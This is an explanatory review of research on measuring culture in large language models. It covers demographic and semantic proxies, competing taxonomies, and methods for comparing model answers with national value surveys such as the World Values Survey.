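# Measuring culture in large language models: proxies, critiques and adaptation

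## What researchers mean by culture, and why they measure it through stand-ins

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions from people in most countries. Those people differ in what they eat, how they greet an elder and what they think a daughter owes her parents, and a fast-growing body of research examines how well the models handle such differences. A typical study asks a model about customs or values and compares its answers with those of a particular group of people. In March 2026, Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues searched the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language technology, for "culture" or "cultural" and found more than 700 papers from the previous two years (*CultureMINE*, 2026).

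In *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs*, Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) reviewed more than 90 papers on culture in LLMs and found that none explicitly defined culture. Researchers instead measured stand-ins, such as survey answers from a country or the food its people eat.

The way a model learns gives us reason to expect trouble. In the first and longest stage of training, the model reads a passage of text and guesses the next word, and a training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right word slightly more likely. What the model later writes about new parents therefore depends on what people have written about them, and how often. If most of those passages describe American baby showers, the model will tend to give an American answer to a question that doesn't mention a place.

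People have written far more in some languages than in others. Common Crawl, a nonprofit whose archive of web pages feeds many training sets, acknowledges that the archive holds too much English. English's share of the web depends on whether one counts websites or pages. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* gives English 49.5% of websites in August 2026. OBDILCI's *www state of multilingualism* gives English about 20% of pages, Chinese 19% and Hindi under 4%.

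Developers then train the model further on smaller sets of instructions, preferred answers and worked reasoning, which contain less about how people live. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) used a model to label 5.6 million samples from public datasets. It labelled about 65% of the samples from a multilingual web collection as cultural, compared with 12% for a set that teaches models to follow instructions and under 1% for a set of reasoning problems. The exact shares are not very reliable, because human annotators often disagreed about what counted as cultural. The drop is still plausible, since the later sets focus heavily on mathematics and other technical subjects.

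People whose customs rarely appear in a model's training text may get worse help from it, such as advice that would embarrass them at a wedding or a letter that no one in their town would send. The model may also fill the gap with stereotypes, for instance about caste. If people everywhere draft their messages with the same few systems, their writing may drift towards one dominant style, and Adilazuarda and colleagues fear this process could reinforce itself. To find out how often these problems occur, a researcher has to decide which culture a user belongs to and what that culture expects.

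### Why the word resists definition

In everyday speech, "culture" has at least three senses. It can mean the heritage people hand down, such as music, art and cooking. It can mean manners between people, such as who speaks first in a meeting or how one turns down an invitation. Or it can mean a group's whole way of life, which sets it apart from other groups. Adilazuarda and colleagues list all three, and the papers they reviewed tended to use the last and broadest, if they described culture at all.

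A model can do well on one sense of culture and badly on another. For example, it might name every dish at a Keralan wedding feast but write an invitation too blunt for the family to use. Culture in the sense of a way of life is even harder to measure, because it covers too much for any list of questions to sample fairly.

Cultural groups are as hard to define as culture itself. A nurse in Chennai might be Indian, Tamil-speaking, Christian, middle-class and twenty-six. Each of these memberships brings its own expectations, and which ones matter depends on the situation, so the hospital's may matter on the ward and the church's at a baptism. People also tend to identify with a group in contrast to the people around them, so she may feel most Tamil in Delhi and most Indian in London. No single label for her culture is enough to answer every question about her correctly.

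AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) explain in *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* that anthropologists have argued for more than a century over what culture means, and that many now treat it as something people enact and dispute. Tests of language models mostly treat culture more simply. The 20 tests that AlKhamissi and colleagues examined usually treated it as facts to recall or attitudes to survey.

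### Knowledge, alignment and adaptation

The phrase "culturally aware" covers three different questions, and an example from *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) helps to separate them. A guest at a birthday party hands the host a wrapped present. In Indonesia, according to the country profile the researchers used, the host sets it aside and opens it later.

Cultural knowledge is what a model can correctly state or predict about a group, such as that Indonesians do not open presents straight away. Using the term does not imply that the model understands what it states. Cultural alignment is how closely the values a model expresses match those on record for a group. Researchers often examine the model's default answer, the one it gives when the question names no country, and ask whose outlook it resembles. Cultural adaptation means changing a model's behaviour to suit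 a group. A user might do this by mentioning Jakarta, or a developer by retraining the model.

Naming a country in the prompt can sharply change a model's answers. Arif and colleagues asked three models for advice without naming a country, and the advice fitted the documented norms of five English-speaking countries more often than those of the other 70, by 22 to 26 percentage points. When the prompt named the country, the gap shrank to between 7 and 9 points. In many cases, then, the models had knowledge of local norms that didn't show in their default answers, and a study of those answers alone would have wrongly concluded that the models lacked it.

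Published definitions often fail to separate cultural knowledge, alignment and adaptation. *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment* (2026) defines alignment as modelling how people use language in a given cultural context, with an emphasis on "culturally grounded knowledge and practices", which is broad enough to include nearly everything. Chakraborty and colleagues distinguish more clearly, sorting the field into nine capabilities and separating cultural knowledge from two kinds of alignment: predicting how a population answers a value survey, and behaving in line with a culture's values or switching between cultures on request. Their categories still overlap, because predicting a population's answers is strictly a matter of knowledge, just as a pollster can forecast a vote without sharing the voters' opinions, and switching on request is adaptation.

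The distinction matters in practice because a model that lacks the facts needs better data or a reference source, while one that has the facts but answers as if the user were American may only need the user's location.

### One question, three groups

A proxy of culture is something measurable that a study uses in place of culture itself. Asking the same question about different groups shows what a proxy does. For example, a researcher who wants to know how a model portrays Indian culture might start by asking it, "What gift do people bring to new parents?"

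When the question is about India, it has a single right answer only if everyone in the country shares the custom. *Common to Whom?* (Madhusudan, More and colleagues, 2026) put almost the same question to people from five regions. People from the north said jewellery, those from the south said bangles, those from the east and west said clothes, and those from the centre said jewellery and sweets.

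When the question is asked in Hindi and names no place, the researcher has to infer the group from the language. In the 2011 census, 43.63% of Indians were counted under Hindi, according to Factly, an Indian data-journalism site. That category covers 56 mother tongues, including Bhojpuri and Rajasthani, and The Hindu, a national newspaper, puts the share who named Hindi itself at about 26%. Few of the people counted under Hindi live in the far south. The Census of India's *Distribution of the 22 Scheduled Languages* lists 393,380 in Tamil Nadu, a state of some 72 million, and 51,928 in Kerala. Many more Indians speak Hindi as a second language, but the group it identifies is mainly in the north and centre. If a model answered the Hindi question with "jewellery", that might be a good answer for Hindi speakers but a poor one for India as a whole.

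For South India, the question does have a recorded answer, bangles. Madhusudan and colleagues recruited only five participants per region through an online platform and recorded a regional answer when at least four of them agreed. They warn that their recruits may lean towards Indians who speak English and use the internet. South India is a better stand-in for a culture than the whole country, but it still includes speakers of Tamil, Telugu, Kannada and Malayalam, with different cooking and festivals.

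Before any of this, the researcher also chose to ask about gifts. Adilazuarda and colleagues call the attribute that defines the group a demographic proxy and the subject matter of the questions a semantic proxy, and every study has both. They consider the use of proxies "wholly sensible", and it is hard to see how else a researcher could study a concept this loose. The mistake is to test a model on presents for new parents and then report that it understands South Indian culture.

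### The standard tools

Most studies in the field use a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with reference answers and a scoring rule, so that researchers can compare models on equal terms. MBZUAI's *Culture and bias in LLMs* (2024) cautions that a model's score on those questions may not describe how it behaves in everyday use.

A probe is a question that a researcher puts to a model to study its behaviour. A multiple-choice probe supplies the possible answers, which makes scoring trivial. An open-ended probe lets the model write its own answer, which a person or another model has to judge. Madhusudan and colleagues used both. To test knowledge, they asked, "In South India, what is the most common gift given to new parents?" and had a second model mark the free answer as correct, partly correct or incorrect. To test the model's default, they removed the region from the question and offered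 jewellery, bangles, clothes or sweets. Every option is right somewhere in India, so the choice shows which region's custom the model treats as the Indian one. However, the option for the central region was only sweets, although that region's answer was jewellery and sweets.

The test format also affects the score. When Arif and colleagues named the country and offered two options, the three models they tested picked the documented behaviour 76% to 87% of the time, while guessing would score 50%. When the same models wrote their own advice, it matched the documented norm only 58% to 75% of the time.

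To measure values, researchers borrowed data that social scientists had gathered long before chatbots existed. The World Values Survey (WVS) is an international project that has given a standard questionnaire to representative national samples since 1981. Its seven waves up to 2020 covered almost 120 societies and topics including religion, family, work, democracy and the roles of men and women. Adilazuarda and colleagues reproduce a typical prompt based on a WVS item about claiming government benefits without being entitled to them. The model must report whether people in a named country believe such claims are never justifiable, always justifiable or something in between. If the prompt named no country and asked for the model's own view, the same item would test the model's default values.

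The Dutch researcher Geert Hofstede described culture more compactly, with a handful of scores for each country. While working at IBM he helped to run a staff survey in more than 70 countries, and he later analysed some 117,000 questionnaires. He averaged the answers by country and looked for groups of questions whose averages rose and fell together. Each group became a "dimension" with a scale from roughly 0 to 100. Four dimensions came mainly from the IBM data, a fifth from work with the psychologist Michael Bond, and a sixth from Michael Minkov's analysis of the World Values Survey. The definitions below follow Hofstede's *The 6D model of national culture*.

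| Dimension | In a country with a high score, people tend to | A sample question |
|---|---|---|
| Individualism | feel independent more than part of a larger whole | How important is interesting work to you? |
| Power distance | accept and expect unequal power, even when they have little | How important is a superior you can respect? |
| Masculinity | expect men to be tough and prize winning | How important is recognition for good performance? |
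| Uncertainty avoidance | feel anxious about the unknown and want fixed habits | How is your health these days? |
| Long-term orientation | see the world as changing and prepare for the future | How important is thrift? |
| Indulgence | approve of following impulses and enjoying life | Are you a happy person? |

The question about health is part of uncertainty avoidance because national averages on it correlated with national averages on questions about anxiety and ambiguity. This pattern holds between countries, so it doesn't show that an individual who feels ill is more likely to avoid uncertainty. Geert Hofstede acknowledged such limits. He called countries "no more than a convenient proxy for societies" and compared his world maps to rough maps of climate. Studies of language models often use the scores less cautiously than he did.

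Another term that comes up constantly is WEIRD, which stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic. It comes from *The weirdest people in the world?* (2010), an article by Joe Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan. They reviewed comparative research on perception, fairness, moral reasoning and other subjects, and found that people from such societies were frequent outliers, and so a poor basis for claims about human beings in general. According to a Cognition and Culture blog post about the article, also titled *The weirdest people in the world?*, these societies supply as much as 80% of study participants but hold 12% of the world's population. Writers on language models now also apply the label to systems whose default answers resemble those of this minority. WEIRD is a poor name for a culture because it describes a skewed sample, which includes people as different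 as a Texan rancher and a Danish civil servant.

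## Reviews of the literature: demographic and semantic proxies

### How Adilazuarda and colleagues sorted the field

The terms "demographic proxy" and "semantic proxy" come from a survey that Adilazuarda and colleagues presented in November 2024 at EMNLP, a leading language technology conference. They searched the ACL Anthology and Google Scholar for the words "culture", "cultural", "culturally", "norms", "social", "values", "socio", "moral" and "ethics". They then added papers from two other conferences, removed irrelevant results by hand and kept 90 papers from 2020 to 2024.

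The survey leaves out studies of speech and images, and studies of culture that didn't involve a large language model. Despite the word "Modeling" in its title, it also leaves out research on adapting models to a culture. A developer can learn from it how researchers test models, but not whether better prompts or retraining would help.

Adilazuarda and colleagues checked each paper for how the researchers defined culture, how they probed the model, and which languages and cultures they covered. Almost all the researchers had judged models only by their answers, without examining internal states. None had explicitly defined culture, so Adilazuarda and colleagues inferred what it meant in each study from the data. For example, if a team had tested a model with questions about Indonesian food, culture in that study meant Indonesia and food. They then grouped similar kinds of data under 12 labels.

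Seven of the labels are demographic proxies: region, language, ethnicity, religion, race, gender and education. The other five are semantic proxies: emotions and values; food and drink; social and political relations; basic actions and technology; and names. Adilazuarda and colleagues also mention age and social class as ways to define a group, with Gen Z and the Indian middle class as examples, but their chart of papers has no label for age or class.

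Researchers can choose the group and the subject independently. For example, the prompt about claiming government benefits comes from a study of ChatGPT by Yong Cao and colleagues (2023), which uses country and language as demographic proxies and emotions and values as its semantic proxy. Cao and colleagues could have kept the question and asked what Catholics or pensioners believe about benefits, or kept the country and asked what people there eat for breakfast. Either test would still count as research on culture.

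Some pairings of demographic and semantic proxies are much easier to study than others. National value surveys already report values by country, but a researcher studying kinship terms by caste would probably have to collect new data.

The scheme also fits the papers less well than its description suggests. Adilazuarda and colleagues write that both kinds of proxy apply to any study, yet they count only 55 of the 90 papers as having a semantic proxy. This is partly because some teams tried to cover a culture as a whole. One team drew its questions from government websites, history textbooks and exams, which cover many subjects. Such a study has a semantic proxy only if a broad mix of subjects counts as one.

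### What the counts show

Of the 90 papers, 37 used region as a proxy, 35 used language, and 17 of these used both, so about six in ten used at least one. Adilazuarda and colleagues note that region and language are strongly correlated, especially when the regions are countries, so adding one to the other may do little to narrow down the group. "Region" also covers very different scales. One team studied Jakarta because they doubted that Indonesia had a general culture to test, while another grouped etiquette from more than 50 countries into five broad regions.

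Teams typically built a dataset for one region or language and compared a model's performance on it with the model's performance on Western culture, usually American, or on English. Adilazuarda and colleagues call this contrast "sociologically problematic" because the West contains as many different groups and practices as anywhere else. They still consider it useful in practice for showing that models represent non-Western practices poorly.

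That judgement seems fair. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions about American food correctly but only 60% of those about Indonesian food. The gap is worth acting on, even though "American food" lumps together Louisiana and Minnesota. But the developer still doesn't know whether the model serves people in Louisiana well. Almost all the studies concluded that models do better on Western culture or English, and a study that treats the West as a single point of comparison can't show which groups within it the models serve poorly.

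Adilazuarda and colleagues also argue that the choice of demographic proxies follows the Western discussion of diversity and inclusion, where race and gender get a lot of attention but caste, which may matter more to an Indian user, gets little. The one exception they cite is Dammu and colleagues (2024), who had models write conversations between characters of different castes and found significant bias and stereotyping.

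Studies of gender, race and religion also focused mostly on discrimination. They tested whether a model stereotyped a group, but rarely whether it could describe the group's own customs. A model could pass a test for insults against Sikhs but be unable to explain how a visitor should behave at a langar, the free communal meal at a Sikh temple.

Emotions and values were the most studied semantic proxies, appearing in 25 of the 55 papers. That is 45%, although Adilazuarda and colleagues call it a majority. The wording seems to be left over from their March 2024 draft, which counted 19 of 32 papers. They suggest that values are popular partly because of current interest in AI ethics, and partly because researchers can use existing questions, such as those in the World Values Survey and the Defining Issues Test, a set of moral dilemmas from psychology.

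The search terms might also have inflated the figure, but they are unlikely to be the main reason it is so high. "Norms", "values", "moral" and "ethics" all favour papers on values, yet the share of such papers was even higher in the March search of the ACL Anthology, which used only "culture" and "cultural".

Adilazuarda and colleagues classified subject matter using a list of 21 semantic domains, or areas of word meaning. Their chart has labels for only four of these domains, plus names, a category they added. They report finding no studies of kinship, time, quantity, spatial relations, the body, or pronouns and other function words.

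Hindi has three words for "you": the formal *aap*, the ordinary *tum* and the familiar *tu*. Sitaram and colleagues (2023) found that ChatGPT chose between them by the tone of the English sentence it was translating, using *aap* if the sentence was polite, *tu* if it contained slang and *tum* otherwise. Hindi speakers also consider age, status and their relationship with the listener. A grandson who jokes with his grandfather in slang may still be expected to call him *aap*, so ChatGPT's *tu* would make him sound disrespectful.

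Adilazuarda and colleagues' own description of this study suggests that pronouns had received a little attention. A later survey also lists work by Shwartz (2022) on how expressions of time differ between cultures. A keyword search can easily miss research on kinship or time, because the titles may not include the word "culture". The counts are also going out of date quickly, given how many newer papers Chakraborty and colleagues found, and are best read as a description of how the field began.

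### Where the 21 domains come from

The list of domains comes from *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment* (Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan, 2020), which examines whether everyday words mean the same thing in different languages. The researchers took words for 1,010 concepts in 41 languages and sorted the concepts into 21 domains, such as animals for "dog" and the body for "nose", using Concepticon, an existing scheme for organising word lists. The domains were a way to arrange a vocabulary, and nobody had picked them as the subjects on which cultures differ most.

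Thompson and colleagues compared meanings using software that represents each word by the contexts in which it appears in Wikipedia. In English, the closest neighbours of "beautiful" included "colourful", "love" and "delicate", with similarity scores between 0.51 and 0.55. The French translations of those words were less similar to *beau*, at 0.20 to 0.32. For each concept, Thompson and colleagues calculated how well the similarities in one language correlated with those in the other. They repeated the calculation starting from the second language and averaged the two results. A high score means a word and its translation have a similar pattern of neighbours.

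Words for numbers, periods of time and close relatives matched best, with scores from 0.49 to 0.84. "Food" scored 0.42 and "sad" 0.32, while "feather" and "branch" scored only 0.12. For comparison, English words averaged 0.53 when Thompson and colleagues compared two collections of English text. They also found that words matched better between societies that shared more customs, even after allowing for geography and the history of the languages, which is good evidence that culture and word meaning are related.

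Adilazuarda and colleagues describe word use in all 21 domains as strongly influenced by culture, and they call for research on kinship, time and quantity. But Thompson and colleagues found the closest agreement between languages in those three domains, so a researcher looking for differences in word meaning might do better to start with other domains.

Kinship can still be a useful subject for research on culture. The word "aunt" may be associated with much the same words in two languages even if their speakers disagree about whether an aunt may scold her nephew or should live with his family. A comparison of word meanings could easily miss such differences, which matter a great deal to someone who asks a chatbot for advice about a family quarrel.

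### Rival ways to divide up culture

The March 2024 draft covered only 39 papers, but it had a third axis, which Adilazuarda and colleagues called language-culture interaction. They adapted it from Hershcovich, Frank and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges and Strategies in Cross-Cultural NLP*, where NLP stands for natural language processing. Hershcovich and colleagues describe four ways in which cultures vary that matter for language technology:

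- **Form and style** is how people express something. A Polish speaker can politely offer help with a command, where an English speaker would find a command rude and expect a question.
- **Common ground** is what people can assume others know, including the concepts they use. A translator has to decide whether a Danish *kop* is a cup or a mug.
- **Aboutness** is what people care to talk about. Researchers often test opinion-detecting software on beer reviews, which mean little where nobody drinks beer.
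- **Objectives and values** are what people strive for. They include the aims of researchers themselves, who prize novelty more than some traditional communities do.

Adilazuarda and colleagues used all of these except form and style. Their chart listed ten papers under objectives and values, eleven under common ground and none under aboutness. The published survey still discusses aboutness, but its main scheme has only demographic and semantic proxies.

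Without the third axis, quite different studies can look alike. One researcher might test whether a model can say what Indonesians eat to break the Ramadan fast. A second might test whether it mentions Ramadan when a user in Jakarta asks for a meal plan, and a third whether it can word a dinner invitation politely. All three studies would be about Indonesia and food, but Hershcovich and colleagues would class the first as a study of common ground, the second as one of aboutness, and the third as one of form and style.

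Hershcovich and colleagues also warn against treating language and culture as interchangeable. English speakers don't share a single worldview, while the Nordic countries have a relatively uniform culture across several languages. If they are right, the 35 papers that used language as a proxy may have grouped together people from different cultures and separated people who share one.

Hershcovich and colleagues' category of values raises a further problem, which they don't claim to solve. Developers should respect a community's values but avoid reinforcing attitudes that harm some of its members. They recommend working with people from the culture, who are best placed to judge what an outsider may reasonably challenge. That helps, but members of a community often disagree about this too, so a developer still has to decide whom to ask.

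In *Culturally Aware and Adapted NLP* (2025), Liu, Gurevych and Korhonen review 127 papers and offer a working definition of culture as the ideas, language and practices that people in a society share and that develop as they interact. They object that earlier schemes, including those of Hershcovich and Adilazuarda, neglect this social side.

Liu and colleagues' scheme has 11 elements in three branches. The ideational branch contains concepts, knowledge, values, norms and morals, and artifacts such as poems. The linguistic branch contains dialects, and styles or genres. The social branch contains relationships, context, communicative goals and demographics. Demographics is one of the 11 elements here, but half of the scheme in Adilazuarda and colleagues' earlier survey. Liu and colleagues also reviewed methods for adapting models, which the earlier survey left out.

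The social branch covers what a country and a topic don't capture. Chinese, for example, has different words for older and younger siblings, so a translator working from English needs to know which of two brothers is older. In Korea or Japan, the right level of politeness depends on who is speaking to whom. Liu and colleagues listed only three datasets on communicative goals, such as refusing a request or apologising, but dozens on values, a category in which they include social bias and hate speech.

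In *Survey of Cultural Awareness in Language Models*, Pawar, Park and colleagues (2025) covered more than 300 papers, including work on images, video and audio. They took their account of culture from the anthropologist Leslie White, who located culture in people's minds, in the interactions between people and in the objects they make. However, they organised text benchmarks by grouping papers with similar tasks, which produced eight domains: academic knowledge, commonsense knowledge, social values, norms and morals, bias and stereotypes, toxicity and safety, emotions, and linguistics.

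Separating academic from commonsense knowledge is particularly useful because several teams have built tests from local school and professional exams, which measure academic as well as cultural knowledge. Pawar and colleagues report that about 58% of the questions in one such Arabic test are cultural, but only about 20% in a Korean one. A model could score respectably on the Korean test by knowing chemistry and law, with little idea of how Koreans live.

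The schemes classify even small, simple datasets differently. FORK (Palta and Rudinger, 2023) has 184 questions about food customs and tests for cultural bias in models that reason about everyday life. The table shows where it belongs in each scheme. Hershcovich and colleagues wrote before FORK existed, so its place in their scheme is based on their definitions.

| Scheme | Where FORK belongs | A distinction the scheme makes |
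|---|---|---|
| Adilazuarda and colleagues | Food and drink, with no demographic label | The group of people and the subject matter |
| Hershcovich and colleagues | Common ground | What people know and what they care to discuss |
| Liu and colleagues | Values, under bias | Ideas and the relationships in which people use them |
| Pawar and colleagues | Commonsense knowledge | Everyday knowledge and exam knowledge |

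Liu and colleagues treat FORK as a test of bias, while Pawar and colleagues treat it as a test of knowledge. Both readings are reasonable, because either bias or missing knowledge can lead a model to a wrong answer. FORK's questions differ in how explicitly they mention a country, so comparing them could show whether a model lacks a fact or only assumes the wrong country. Classifying the whole dataset as a test of one or the other hides this difference.

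The disagreement also affects claims about the whole field. Adilazuarda and colleagues counted FORK as a study of food, while Liu and colleagues listed it under values. Estimates of the share of research devoted to values, such as 25 out of 55, therefore depend partly on who sorts the papers.

### From description to definition

Adilazuarda and colleagues introduced the terms "demographic proxies" and "semantic proxies" to describe other people's studies. They doubted that a single practical definition of culture was possible, and recommended that researchers state which proxies their data represent. Some later researchers have used the terms to define culture.

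Saha, Pandey and Choudhury (2025), in *Meta-Cultural Competence*, define culture for the purposes of language technology as "an intersection of demographic and semantic proxies". Their examples of cultures include Indonesian males, language-technology researchers with a social media presence, and dog lovers from Albuquerque. Monojit Choudhury also co-wrote the 2024 survey.

Saha and colleagues use this definition to argue that there are far too many cultures to test, since any group can combine with any subject. Two hundred countries and 21 domains give 4,200 combinations, without counting religion, age or occupation. A model that does well on every existing benchmark may still fail with the next group of users. Saha and colleagues conclude that developers should aim for what they call meta-cultural competence, the ability to notice an unfamiliar culture and learn about it quickly.

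They illustrate this with an octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands. It listens to pairs of friends and learns to imitate one friend well enough to fool the other. Then a new pair arrives, with different memories and habits, and the patterns it learned no longer work. The octopus does best if it notices the change, keeps the conversation going for a while and goes back to listening.

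This argument requires only that groups and subjects combine in a huge number of ways, not that every combination is a culture. The definition has trouble with the stronger claim. "Indonesian males" names a group but no subject, so it isn't an intersection of the two kinds of proxy. Whether dog lovers from Albuquerque share a way of life is an empirical question, yet the definition counts them as a culture, along with left-handed accountants in Oslo who eat fish. Saha and colleagues also write that culture involves a sense of "us versus them", which would rule out the accountants, but they leave this out of the formal definition.

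Leiter, Song and colleagues (2026) use the terminology more loosely in *ExCAM*. ExCAM is a set of language models that they trained to report cultural errors in a text, such as stereotypes or false claims about customs. A text loses one point for each minor error and five for each major one. On a test set with equal numbers of correct and faulty texts, ExCAM correctly identified whether a text contained an error about 80% of the time, which was better than GPT-5.

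To train it, Leiter and colleagues combined nine existing benchmarks. They counted a text as cultural, and included it, if it had at least one explicit or implicit demographic proxy, such as a region, name, ethnicity or religion. The rule does not depend on subject matter, so read literally, it might admit a question about rainfall in Kenya. It might also exclude advice to open a present straight away if nothing in the text pointed to a group, even though following that advice in Jakarta could embarrass the host. Leiter and colleagues also treat names as demographic, whereas Adilazuarda and colleagues listed them as semantic. Both choices make sense, because a name can be the topic of a question or a hint about who someone is.

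A more serious problem appears in one of their examples. They give ExCAM a question from an international opinion survey and ask for an answer typical of Malaysia. The most common Malaysian answer was "Not too well", so they count "Not well at all" as a cultural error, though some Malaysians presumably gave that answer. Marking it wrong as a guess about the most common opinion is fair, but calling it a cultural error suggests that those Malaysians are mistaken about their own culture. A developer who used ExCAM to correct a chatbot could remove minority opinions from its answers.

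Two papers are not enough to show that the whole field has changed its idea of culture. Leiter and colleagues present their rule in a footnote as a way to accommodate their chosen datasets, and Saha and colleagues discuss aspects of culture that their formula omits. Still, a convenient definition spreads easily, especially when it is part of a tool that others can download and run.

The word "proxy" is useful because it implies that a measure leaves something out. If a school treats library loans as a proxy for how much its pupils read, a teacher can ask whether the children finish the books. That question no longer makes sense if the school defines reading as borrowing. Likewise, if culture is defined as a group combined with a subject, nobody can ask whether questions about food in Indonesia are a good way to learn about Indonesian culture.

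EtiCor, one of the datasets in the survey, collects etiquette rules from the dos and don'ts on travel websites. Its proxies are region and etiquette. If its creators had instead asked local people how they behave and why, the proxies would have been the same, but the content could have been very different. For example, a travel site may tell visitors to accept a second helping, while a local might explain that the offer is a formality and that a polite guest refuses it twice. Adilazuarda and colleagues worry that communities with little text online are especially likely to be known through outsiders' descriptions. Researchers who want to claim that a model understands a culture therefore need to report who supplied the answers, as well as the group and the subject, and check whether people in that group recognise the answers.

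## Value surveys: comparing a model's answers with national populations

In most research on a model's values, researchers ask the model questions that people in many countries have already answered, then measure how far its answers are from those of each country's respondents. If the model's answers are closest to the Dutch ones, the researchers conclude that its values resemble those of the Netherlands.

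The human data in this comparison are strong. According to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), the seventh wave of the WVS collected answers from 93,728 people in 64 countries between 2017 and 2022. The model's answers depend much more on the researcher, who decides how to word the prompt, whether to allow a neutral answer, and whether to record one answer or hundreds.

### Two ways to measure the distance

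In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic, which makes Claude, compared a model's whole distribution of answers with each country's. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, contains 353 WVS questions and 2,203 questions from the Pew Research Center's global attitudes surveys. Each prompt stopped just before the letter of an answer, and they recorded the probability the model assigned to each letter. They treated a 70% probability of "yes" as if 70% of a population had said yes.

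Suppose that in the country itself, 40% say yes and 60% say no. The calculation first averages the two distributions, which gives a midpoint of 55% and 45%. It then measures how far each distribution is from that midpoint:

D = Σ p × log₂(p / m)

Here p is the share of people (or of the model's probability) behind one answer, m is the midpoint's share for that answer, and Σ means the sum over all the answers. For the model, D is 0.7 × log₂(0.7/0.55) + 0.3 × log₂(0.3/0.45), or about 0.068. For the country, it is about 0.065. The Jensen-Shannon distance is the square root of the average of these two values, or about 0.26. The similarity is one minus this distance, or about 0.74. Identical distributions score 1, and distributions with no answer in common score 0. A country's overall score is its average similarity over all questions.

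This measure penalises a model for missing disagreement within a country. If a country is evenly divided on a yes-or-no question, a model that always answers yes scores only 0.44. But the measure ignores the order of the options. If everyone in a country chose "agree strongly", a model that always answered "agree" would score 0, and so would one that always answered "disagree strongly".

The other common measure uses the Inglehart-Welzel map, which the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel developed to compare countries. It uses answers to ten survey questions, on topics including happiness, trust in other people, national pride, the importance of God and whether abortion is justifiable. Principal component analysis finds the two weighted combinations of answers that best separate the countries, and these form the map's axes. One axis runs from survival values, which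 stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance of diversity. The other runs from traditional to secular values.

A researcher can apply the same weights to a model's answers and measure the straight-line (Euclidean) distance from the model to any country or to another model. For example, *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) places GPT-4o at (3.66, 0.18) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at (1.28, 0.39), so the distance between them is √((3.66 − 1.28)² + (0.18 − 0.39)²), or about 2.4.

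The map is easy to read, but two countries can share a point even though their people answer several of the ten questions differently. The map also can't show how much people within a country disagree, because each country is a single point.

### The first results

Durmus and colleagues tested one model, which Anthropic had trained mostly on English text. By default, its answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. When the prompt asked how someone from a particular country would respond, its answers generally became most similar to those of people in that country. Translating the questions did not have this effect.

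Individual answers matched the survey results less well. When Pew asked whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, about 31% of Russians called it unacceptable and 42% called it acceptable. The model's default answer gave under 1% to "unacceptable". When the prompt named Russia, that rose to 74%, with only 0.5% for "acceptable", and the accompanying explanation was that Russians hold traditional family values.

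Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) used the map in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*. The version published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2024 covers 107 countries and territories and five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o. For all but GPT-3, they averaged the answers over ten wordings of the prompt, which told the model it was someone such as "an average human being" or "a typical person". All five models leaned towards self-expression values and were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was 0.20 from Finland on the map and 4.10 from Jordan.

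Tao and colleagues then told the models that they were born and living in a particular country. GPT-4o's average distance from the real national positions fell from 2.42 to 1.57, and the match improved for 71% of countries and territories. For some it became much worse:

| Country or territory | GPT-4o's distance by default | Distance when the prompt named it |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 4.10 | 0.36 |
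| Taiwan | 2.40 | 3.94 |
| Switzerland | 0.45 | 2.48 |
| Finland | 0.20 | 2.43 |

GPT-4o started only 0.20 from Finland, which left almost no room to improve, so a small move away is unsurprising. But a move of more than two units suggests that it exaggerated whatever it associated with Finns. A Finnish user who mentioned Finland to get more suitable answers could have received less suitable ones.

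### More recent models

Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, found a similar pattern in four newer models. They used 101 WVS questions and 13 countries, and asked each question in a language the country's respondents had used. They compared three ways to mention the country. The user could say "I am from Jordan", tell the model to answer as if it were from Jordan, or ask how someone from Jordan would answer.

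They scored the gap between each answer and the national distribution from 0 to 1. For questions with ordered options, they used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far people's answers would have to move along the options to match the model's, so "agree" and "agree strongly" count as close. The table shows how much each prompt narrowed the gap compared with asking in English without naming a country. A negative number means the gap widened.

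| Model | "I am from…" | "Answer as if you are from…" | "How do you think someone from… would answer?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

The starting gaps were between about 0.31 and 0.37, so even the best prompts removed only around a fifth of the gap. This understates how well the models did, because each gave only one answer per question and prompt, and a single answer can't match a divided country. If 60% of people say yes and 40% say no, the best possible answer still leaves a gap of 0.4.

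Results for Jordan improved most with three of the four models, while those for Britain, Canada and the United States improved little. With Qwen, results for all three of these countries got worse, even when the prompt asked for a prediction. Wedgwood and colleagues suggest that models handle large, well-known contrasts between countries more easily than small ones. The models were best at predicting how religious a country is and much weaker on trust in institutions. GPT-5.4, for instance, failed to predict the unusually high trust that Chinese respondents reported.

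### When the format of the question changes

All these studies assume that a model's answers reflect something fairly stable about the model. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested that assumption and two related ones on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large.

They first tested stability, meaning whether a model's apparent values stay the same when the format changes but the meaning doesn't. They took 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA that people in 15 countries had answered on a four-point scale. In one variation they reversed the options, so that 1 meant "not at all important" instead of "very important". In another they asked the model to write out its answer instead of giving a number. On a scale from 0 to 1, changing the format often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries,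 which was 0.114.

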